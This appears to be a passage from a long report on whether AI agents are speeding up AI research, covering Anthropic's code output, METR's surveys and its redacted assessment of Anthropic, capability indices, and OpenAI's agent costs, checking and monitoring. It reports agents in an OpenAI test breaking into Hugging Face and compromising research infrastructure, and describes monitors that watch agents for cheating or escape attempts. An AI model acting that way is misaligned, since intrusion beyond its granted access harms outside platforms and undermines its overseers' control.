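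The data also rule out the strictest version of Amdahl's law, if the lines of code are comparable. A researcher who needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and used to spend half her time on each, can at most double both, so she could not produce eight times as much code. Either Anthropic's engineers have changed the mix of what they do, or a line of code represents less work than it did in 2024.

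Kwa takes seriously the second possibility, that agents may use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial of coding tools, the ten developers for whom he could make the comparison wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. His central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold and lowers the simple model's uplift to about 2.1.

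Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, staff merged 2.5 times as many lines as before AI, and two quarters later eight times as many. He doesn't think the newer models write much wordier code than the older ones.

The extra code may also be less valuable. Staff may build dashboards that nobody needs, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. AI may also speed up routine code much more than the critical parts of a training system. When Kwa allows for this, his estimate falls and depends more on his assumptions. He still concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, with a factor of 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

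Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb–Douglas model would then give an uplift of only about 1.6.

Rush's objection is strong. Kwa shows convincingly that the answer hardly depends on how well code replaces other work, but depends heavily on how much of the new code is as useful as the old. Only Anthropic has the data to measure this. The company could, for example, have agents delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and compare what remains.

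A 2.8-fold increase in researchers' productivity would speed up the laboratory's research by less than 2.8 times, because experiments also need compute. A rough formula that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a speedup of about 1.8 times. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

### Trials and surveys

The most direct way to measure AI's effect on productivity is to give people AI for some tasks and not for others. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

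As a measure of the tools, this result is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some had little practice with AI. The error of about 40 percentage points in their beliefs is still relevant, since most later evidence comes from people's own reports of their productivity.

METR ran another trial in late 2025, but such experiments are becoming harder to carry out and interpret. As AI improves, finishing tasks without it for comparison takes relatively more effort. The tasks also change. METR suspects that developers in its trials brought a mixture of tasks, including some they would have thought worth doing only with AI. If so, the measured speed-up would lie somewhere between the two limits in the example of the researcher with eight times as much code.

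METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how AI affected the value of their work separately from its speed. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR asked three questions about value, including how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of the three questions, respondents estimated that AI multiplied their value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

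People who already use AI a lot may have been more inclined to take part. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many participants came from its staff's networks. METR also doubts the highest answers. It examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it could look at, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, or may have given it too much weight.

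Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give higher figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. In later polls, some estimates were as high as 12 times. The March poll asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work that became worthwhile only because of AI. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks instead, and Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below four times.

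OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If six people with agents are as productive as ten without, and everyone contributes equally, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10/6). The gain would be smaller if the last four people added less than the first six, for instance because the team shares a limited number of GPUs.

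The OpenAI answers are weak evidence because they were hypothetical, and nobody had to give anything up. METR's respondents said they would sacrifice a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but some named more than their whole salary, and METR gives the answers little weight. OpenAI's staff do use agents heavily, which suggests that they find them valuable. The company's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, but they had much more compute by then.

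Outside the laboratories, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared programmers' activity with the software they produced. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Testing, reviewing and deciding what to release may have held the programmers back, as Amdahl's law would predict. The weak growth in downloads also suggests that many of the extra releases had little value to users. A laboratory's researchers may choose their extra work better, but judging them by their merged code would measure coding activity, which grew much more than releases or downloads in this study.

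## Measured acceleration of AI progress

Anthropic's engineers could merge eight times as much code without the company's models improving any faster. Finding out whether progress has sped up requires measuring the models at different dates. Acceleration is the later rate of improvement divided by the earlier one. If a company's best score on some scale rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year after that, the acceleration is 1.9.

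The ratio depends heavily on the choice of earlier period. If the company's earlier rate had been 12.5 points a year, the same 19 points would give an acceleration of only 1.5. The ratio also does not show what caused the acceleration. The models may be improving faster because AI helps to build them, or because the company has hired more researchers or bought more chips.

### One score from many benchmarks

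A single benchmark is a poor scale for tracking long-term AI progress, because models may fail almost everything on it one year and solve almost everything two years later. A capability index combines many benchmarks, so the harder ones can still measure progress when the easier ones no longer do. Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic computes its own version, AECI.

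The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, and C, after rescaling, is the model's score on the index.

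Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 4, and a is 1 for both. A model with a capability of 2 should get 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 4 should get 98% and 50%. The hard benchmark separates the two models by 38 points, and the easy one by only 10. If another model is tested only on the hard benchmark and gets 88%, its capability must be about 6.

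According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version of the index includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link its data to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a straight line to the scores in each of two periods and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

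Dividing the slopes removes the error if Anthropic has set its whole scale too high or stretched it evenly, because both slopes change by the same factor, but an uneven stretch changes the ratio. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have capabilities of 2, 4 and 6, so the ratio is 1 and there is no acceleration. Someone who assumes that the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty might score the same models 2, 4 and 7. Their order is unchanged, but the ratio is now 1.5. The benchmark results may fit both scales about equally well, so a point at the top of an index need not represent the same improvement as a point lower down.

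The blogger gleech points out that the same progress looks linear on ECI but exponential on METR's software tasks. If a time horizon grows from one hour to two, four and then eight over equal periods, it gains more hours each time, but its doubling time stays constant. By the usual convention, this trend is steady and accelerates only if the doubling time shortens.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

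METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

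The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones (METR's Models 2, 3 and 4), which finished training between July and October. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try these models itself. METR worked from records and interviews.

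In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

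METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers and got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to real progress and the 1.4 deserves less weight.

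| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, in the technical document for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

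The overall judgement in the last row compares Anthropic's current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also considered interviews and internal measurements that it could not publish, so the judgement isn't simply the 1.9 rounded up. Most but not all of the team agreed with it. It applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. The shadow evaluations are a reason to take this warning seriously, because the agents in them did the engineering well but made poor research decisions.

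METR thinks it could also have underestimated the acceleration. In its list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, it mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR had not expected a large acceleration, because improvements become harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. A company would probably need far more of some other input to speed up noticeably. When progress accelerated anyway, METR had to work out which input had grown.

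METR first looked at training compute. Anthropic's training runs had been getting larger for years, which helps explain why its models improve. But if compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it can't explain why the models improved faster afterwards. METR saw the internal figures and is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. This is important new evidence. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had argued that an unusually large training run was one of the two most plausible explanations for the high scores of Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also considered this explanation, but found no reliable compute figures for recent models. METR's published statement does not exclude faster growth in compute for experiments, which could also help researchers find improvements sooner.

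The interviews produced evidence for more than one cause. In Brinsa's account, one researcher described experiments that people used to skip because coding a single idea could take two days. With AI, the researchers now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

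That number is a judgement. Nobody has run a comparison in which Anthropic works without AI for a year, and Brinsa reports that the company's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR's central estimates also don't amount to a doubling due to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplies this by about 1.67 (2/1.2). The speed-up compared with having no AI at all could be larger than 1.67, because Anthropic's researchers already used AI during the earlier period.

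### Twelve times as productive, twice the progress

In Anthropic's informal polls, staff estimated an average twelvefold gain in October from the company's most capable internal model. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the answers little weight.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey about what the company's model could do. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

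Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a precise meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and having no AI but technical employees who each did four hours of work per hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely. Writing code 12 times as fast would not necessarily meet this standard.

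Even a true twelvefold gain would speed up progress by much less, because experiments also need compute. A simple way to allow for this is

speed-up of progress = (gain in productivity)^b

where b is below 1. Todd reckons that a productivity gain of 1.6 speeds up progress about 1.2 times, which makes b about 0.39. The rough conversion that Kwa (2026) used, from 2.8 to 1.8, makes it about 0.57. With these values, a twelvefold gain would speed up progress between 2.6 and 4.1 times, and a doubling of progress would require a gain of between 3.4 and 6.

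Limited compute therefore explains much of the gap between 12 and 2, but probably not all of it. The rest may come from exaggeration, or from people thinking of tasks that AI does especially well and that they would otherwise have skipped. The calculation also shows why a doubling of progress is a large claim. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood estimated the true productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 in the spring. If that was right, either AI's help has grown very quickly since then or METR overestimates it.

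### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The information METR saw but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, show that Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR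 had used, leaving a summary. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive.

Readers can therefore see the index's estimates and how much they vary, but they have to trust METR that the hidden measurements support a figure of around two, that AI is the main cause, and that no major bottleneck is in sight. Publishing everything would have let other experts try to interpret the evidence, though it might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

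METR disclosed other reasons for caution. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

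Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also promised that Anthropic would publish in the following weeks its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

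His argument is reasonable. If Anthropic has found out which uses of AI speed up research the most, its rivals would want to know. But the same argument would justify hiding evidence that the acceleration is larger than the public thinks, and a company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to control what investors read. The public can't tell from the redacted report which kind of evidence is missing.

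Anthropic's August risk report shows that differences between public and private versions can matter. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further improvement. In the private version, Anthropic was less sure still. It estimated a speedup factor of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

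"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of a 1.97-fold acceleration, but readers could just as easily take it to mean 1.3. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

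### A steadier trend across the industry

The industry as a whole shows much less sign of speeding up. Epoch AI's frontier score, the highest that any developer's model has reached on ECI, has grown by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own figure is 16.4 points a year, which is only 17% higher even if the two are directly comparable. Epoch does find an earlier acceleration, but dates it to early 2024, around the start of METR's reference period. METR therefore compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period in which the industry had already sped up.

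In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. This conflicts with METR's conclusion less than it seems to. Anthropic estimated at the time that AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.5, and METR's central figures also imply that AI alone has contributed less than a doubling.

Todd found that Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index. He suspected that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks. But a reader of his article pointed out that both results came from Anthropic's scores, which Naam had converted to Epoch's scale to compare the model with OpenAI's and Google's. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's own past trend but roughly on trend for the best models in the industry.

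A company that is catching up would produce this pattern. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and Anthropic starts a year 5 points behind and ends it level. Anthropic gains 19 points that year, 1.36 times the industry's rate, although the frontier has not accelerated. Once it has caught up, it can no longer gain by copying what others already know, so its growth should fall back to 14 points a year. METR's lower estimate for all developers fits this explanation, and METR itself notes that an unusually slow early period may have made its figure too high.

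Todd also looked at revenue, which is harder to inflate than a benchmark score. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This acceleration may reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total rather than faster growth at either company, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. For example, if one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, even though neither company has sped up.

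Todd also suggested checking whether Mythos's 80% time horizon would reach about six hours. METR's chart later showed about four hours, which favours the more modest interpretation of the jump, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Models the public has not seen

Public indices can miss an acceleration if companies do not release their best models. METR dates each of Anthropic's models from the day most employees could use it, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

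A growing delay between internal use and public release hides some of the acceleration in AI progress. If employees get a new model one month before the public at the start of a year and four months before at the end, 12 months of progress reaches the public over 15 months. A twofold acceleration inside the company would then look 1.6-fold from outside. A constant delay doesn't have this effect, because it shifts every model by the same amount and leaves the measured rate of progress unchanged.

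Infobae reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document, because METR included the newest unreleased models. Their effect on the shape of the trend may matter more. Public models alone could still support the view that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, as thezvi concedes, but the later internal models make that view hard to maintain.

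A one-off jump and a lasting change in pace look the same at first. Suppose a company normally gains one point a month, and then one model brings an extra four points. Over the first four months, the company gains eight points instead of four, so its pace seems to have doubled. Over the first year, it gains 16 points if the jump was a one-off and 24 if the pace really doubled. Models 2, 3 and 4 kept Anthropic's scores rising quickly after Mythos, which favours a lasting change.

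Still, unreleased models can't account for the whole difference between Anthropic and the industry. The estimate was already 1.7 without the newest models, so most of the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't depend on them. Other developers also have unreleased models, and a fair comparison would need their internal scores too. Most likely, Anthropic has sped up, partly because of AI and partly by catching up, and some of its latest progress doesn't yet appear in the public indices. It is harder to say how much each contributed, because Anthropic removed the part of METR's report containing the evidence that would help most.

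## What agents demand of large organisations

The laboratories that report faster progress are also spending more on agents every month. Suppose an agent at one of them works overnight to test whether a new mixture of training data helps. The laboratory needs chips to run the agent's language model and more chips to train the test models, and all of these chips need electricity, cooling and a building. A program monitors the agent for cheating or attempts to leave the workspace, and a researcher has to check the result in the morning.

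These costs grow for different reasons:

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Running the agents | More agents, longer sessions, more expensive models |
| Experiments | More and larger training runs launched by agents |
| Checking | More finished work, and errors that are harder to see |
| Security and monitoring | More capable agents with access to more systems |
| Power and buildings | All the computing above |

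Detailed public figures exist only for the first.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at list price, which is what an outside developer would pay. In October 2026, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000 a day.

| Use per day at list price | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
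| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The median roughly quadrupled in two months. Some of that increase may be due to price, because switching to a more expensive model raises the dollar value of a researcher's usage even if their agents do no more work.

The median researcher used $2,400 a day, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. The average must be higher, because a tenth of the researchers used at least $23,000 a day. Even if everyone below the median used nothing, the average would be at least 0.4 × 2,400 + 0.1 × 23,000 = $3,260 a day, or $815,000 a year. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

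OpenAI measures agents' running time in agent-workdays of eight hours. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays a day, or about 46 hours, the equivalent of nearly two agents running nonstop per researcher. At their daily peak, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over 10% had at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

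In mid-August, OpenAI had reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the later figure, 5.7, is 11 times the level in May and is measured per calendar day, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.1. If people work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, so running time grew about 2.6-fold after mid-August.

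Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent that runs all night adds the same amount whether it succeeds or fails. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the total includes subagents and agents working in parallel, so 3.1 agent-workdays don't amount to three days of human research.

### List price, real cost and payroll

A laboratory pays less than list price to run its own model. The list price covers profit, customer support and some of the cost of developing the model, while the laboratory's extra cost is mainly chips and electricity. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's figures don't show what the company pays internally. If running the model cost 40% of the list price, the $600,000 would fall to $240,000. Agents can also work at night, on chips that would otherwise be idle.

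But when customers want more computing than the laboratory can supply, a chip that runs a researcher's agent can't serve a paying customer. The laboratory gives up that revenue, so the list price is closer to the true cost of running the agent.

At list price, OpenAI's agent use in September would have cost about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, according to Inc. Russia's report on a letter to the British prime minister. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the letter on 30 November 2026. The comparison is widely repeated as OpenAI spending twice as much on agents as on researchers. It probably rests on OpenAI's own data, because although the institute studied data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers, much of the letter relies on the developers' internal estimates.

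It is at least consistent with the other figures. If use among researchers follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits incomes, then

average = median × e^(s²/2), with s = ln(90th percentile / median) / 1.28

September's figures of $1,500 and $11,000 imply an average of about $5,000 a day, or $1.25 million over 250 days. Half of that is about $630,000, a believable amount of cash pay at a leading laboratory. However, the average depends heavily on the assumed curve, because the few heaviest users account for much of the total.

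Even if the ratio is right, OpenAI may not spend more on agents than on people. If it paid 40% of list price, agents would cost 0.8 times cash pay instead of twice as much, and cash pay excludes shares, which can be a large part of what AI researchers earn.

### Experiments compete for the same chips

Agents increase the demand for experiments because they remove much of the work of setting one up. Suppose a researcher used to run two experiments a week, each taking 100 GPU-hours. If agents can write and launch ten a week, she needs 1,000 GPU-hours instead of 200, plus the compute to run the agents. Agents may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, by writing faster code or stopping failing runs early. If they save 20% per experiment, her ten experiments still take 800 GPU-hours, four times what she used before.

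The experiments an agent runs can easily cost more than the agent itself. Even on Kaggle contests, the GPU for each Malena run cost at least twice as much as the language model.

In OpenAI's survey, staff said they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep their agents. A team with 1,000 GPUs, for example, would rather have 700 with agents than 1,000 without. This gives an idea of how researchers would divide chips between experiments and agents, and it is a reason to move some chips to agents. But if too few are left for experiments, the agents' scripts wait in a queue.

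In another internal poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. If their managers agree, the managers will buy more compute before they hire. But the choice was hypothetical, and researchers may not immediately miss some of what an engineer does, such as noticing when a project is going in the wrong direction.

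Experiments already used most of a laboratory's research compute before agents were common. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving customers. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, other research and unreleased models. Agents make it harder to separate research compute from compute for serving customers, because running an agent for a researcher uses the same kind of computing as answering a customer.

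OpenAI's September report is newer but narrower. On 7 August, the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

We can work out each group's share of compute from those percentages. If Astra-class models started with 1 unit of compute and the others with x, then 0.172x = 0.85 × 0.592, so x is about 2.9. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the GPUs before the restrictions and about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only 2%. These shares come from one kind of training in an unusual month, so they can't replace Epoch's estimate, but they show how quickly a laboratory finds another use for chips freed by a safety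 rule.

### Checking the agents' work

A researcher whose agents run for a combined 46 hours a day can't read everything they produce. If she needs one minute to check every ten minutes of running time, checking takes her 4.6 hours a day. If the running time doubles again, checking will take more than nine hours. She can either check a sample or have other agents do the checking.

According to Inc. Russia, the AI Security Institute expects companies to choose the second option once agents produce more code and experiments than people can examine. It worries that the checking models will miss errors, which will affect the next generation of models. A preprint, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, tries to estimate how much automated research people would have to supervise and examines evidence that this is difficult.

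On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day and corrected more later in the month. A mathematician can find a sign error by reading the proof, but a laboratory may have to rerun an experiment to find out whether a training method works, so checking uses compute as well as people's time.

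### Monitoring and security

Checking means finding out whether a result is right, while monitoring means looking for behaviour the laboratory has forbidden. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, OpenAI says monitoring can use about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. For the median researcher in October, that would add $480 a day at list price.

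Monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the total computing cost. If a project spends $40 on running agents and $60 on experiments, monitoring adds $8, or 8%. But people also have to investigate the alarms. If a thousand researchers each use 46 agent-hours a day, one false alarm per 100 agent-hours means 460 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, dealing with them takes nearly ten people working full-time.

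A security failure can be far more disruptive. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with many more restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the GPUs in Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

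The work also takes staff time. The time OpenAI's staff documented spending on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because the company hired more people and partly because existing researchers moved to this work. OpenAI says the growth picked up after the July incident. Not all of the additional work comes from using agents, since alignment researchers also study how to train better-behaved models.

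### Power and buildings

Once a data centre uses all the electricity its connection can supply, the owner can't simply add chips. If a site has 100 megawatts and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the site can run 50,000 chips. If agents use 10,000 of them, the laboratory has to run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers or find another site.

More efficient chips are an alternative. OpenAI has designed one, called Jalapeño, for running finished models. In the company's tests on three public models, it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak as the commercial systems tested against it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. If that gain held in everyday use, the site's agents could generate 50% to 90% more text on their 20 megawatts. But chips are most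 efficient at peak load, and Jalapeño wouldn't reduce the power that training experiments need. OpenAI planned to start deploying it by the end of 2026.

### A large retailer's bill

A large retailer that wants to predict which customers will leave doesn't need a frontier training run, so its computing costs are much smaller. A hundred runs at Malena's prices would cost between $3,600 and $9,700, including the GPUs. The retailer rents its computers from a cloud provider, so it pays for power and buildings only through the rental price.

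Getting the data to the agent is more work. Orders, loyalty cards, complaint emails and records of service calls may be in four systems run by four departments. Somebody has to decide what the agent may read and whether customers' emails may go to an outside model provider. The agent needs its own account, preferably one that can read the order database but not change it, and the company has to log what the agent does. The agent also needs access to staff, because it may build the useless 98.5% model described earlier unless the service team explains when it phones customers.

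For simpler data tasks, the retailer can keep its data in-house by running a small model, like those García-Carrasco and colleagues tested, on its own computers. It would still have to control what the agent can read and change.

Then staff have to review the changes. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. A company that works this way has to decide who is responsible for that decision. If the retailer's agents propose 20 changes a week and each takes 45 minutes to review, the reviewer spends 15 hours a week on them. At $80 an hour, a year of reviews costs about $60,000, several times the cost of the hundred runs.

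Agents can still become expensive to run when other departments start using them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, among active users at the company, the median output of AI tools in research was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. It had grown 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. OpenAI sells these tools and can run them at cost, so it is a poor guide to how fast the same departments at other companies will adopt them. Some companies are already trying to limit the use of agents. Microsoft is changing its internal guidance to reduce rising token costs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

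### Do the largest organisations gain most?

A frontier laboratory can use its best model before anyone else can buy it. The Rundown AI argues that this gives the laboratory's researchers time to learn how to work with the model, and that a large inference budget lets them do so at scale. It adds that the advantage is hard to measure. The head start may be growing, since the AI Security Institute says companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them.

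OpenAI also has a price advantage because it can run its own models at cost. If a start-up's 50 researchers each used the models as much as OpenAI's median researcher, the start-up would pay $30 million a year at list price. If running the models costs OpenAI 40% of list price, the same use would cost it $12 million.

However, the start-up doesn't have to buy today's best model at today's price. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one smaller model by 80%. The same cut on everything the start-up used would reduce its bill from $30 million to $6 million. Open-weight models also push prices down, because any cloud provider can offer them. They are good enough for a lot of ordinary work, including the bank-customer predictions in Pinchuk's tests.

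This case is strong for the retailer, which needs a useful prediction and may get one from a model a year behind the frontier. A rival laboratory has a harder problem, because it is competing with companies that have the newer model and many more chips for experiments. Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of a large training run, or of the computing time for experiments, such as the 3,000 GPU-hours that each agent had in InnovationEval.

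A large budget for agents does not guarantee better research either. In a July post on spending and AI research, METR (2026) considers it plausible that agents can find good solutions to "textbook" problems without being able to improve a frontier laboratory's highly optimised algorithms. If so, some of the $23,000 a day buys very little, and a smaller laboratory that spends less on agents is at less of a disadvantage than the difference in budgets suggests.

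Among ordinary companies, size helps mainly with fixed costs. If secure access and logging cost $500,000 to set up, a chain with 50 projects pays $10,000 per project, while a smaller chain with two projects pays $250,000. The smaller chain can reduce its setup cost by buying a ready-made service from its cloud provider. It may also have all its orders in one database and a manager who can approve a project the same day, while the large chain may need permission from several departments.

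## Recursive self-improvement and the condition for accelerating growth

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Laboratories now use AI agents for part of this design work, so people can begin to test Good's argument.

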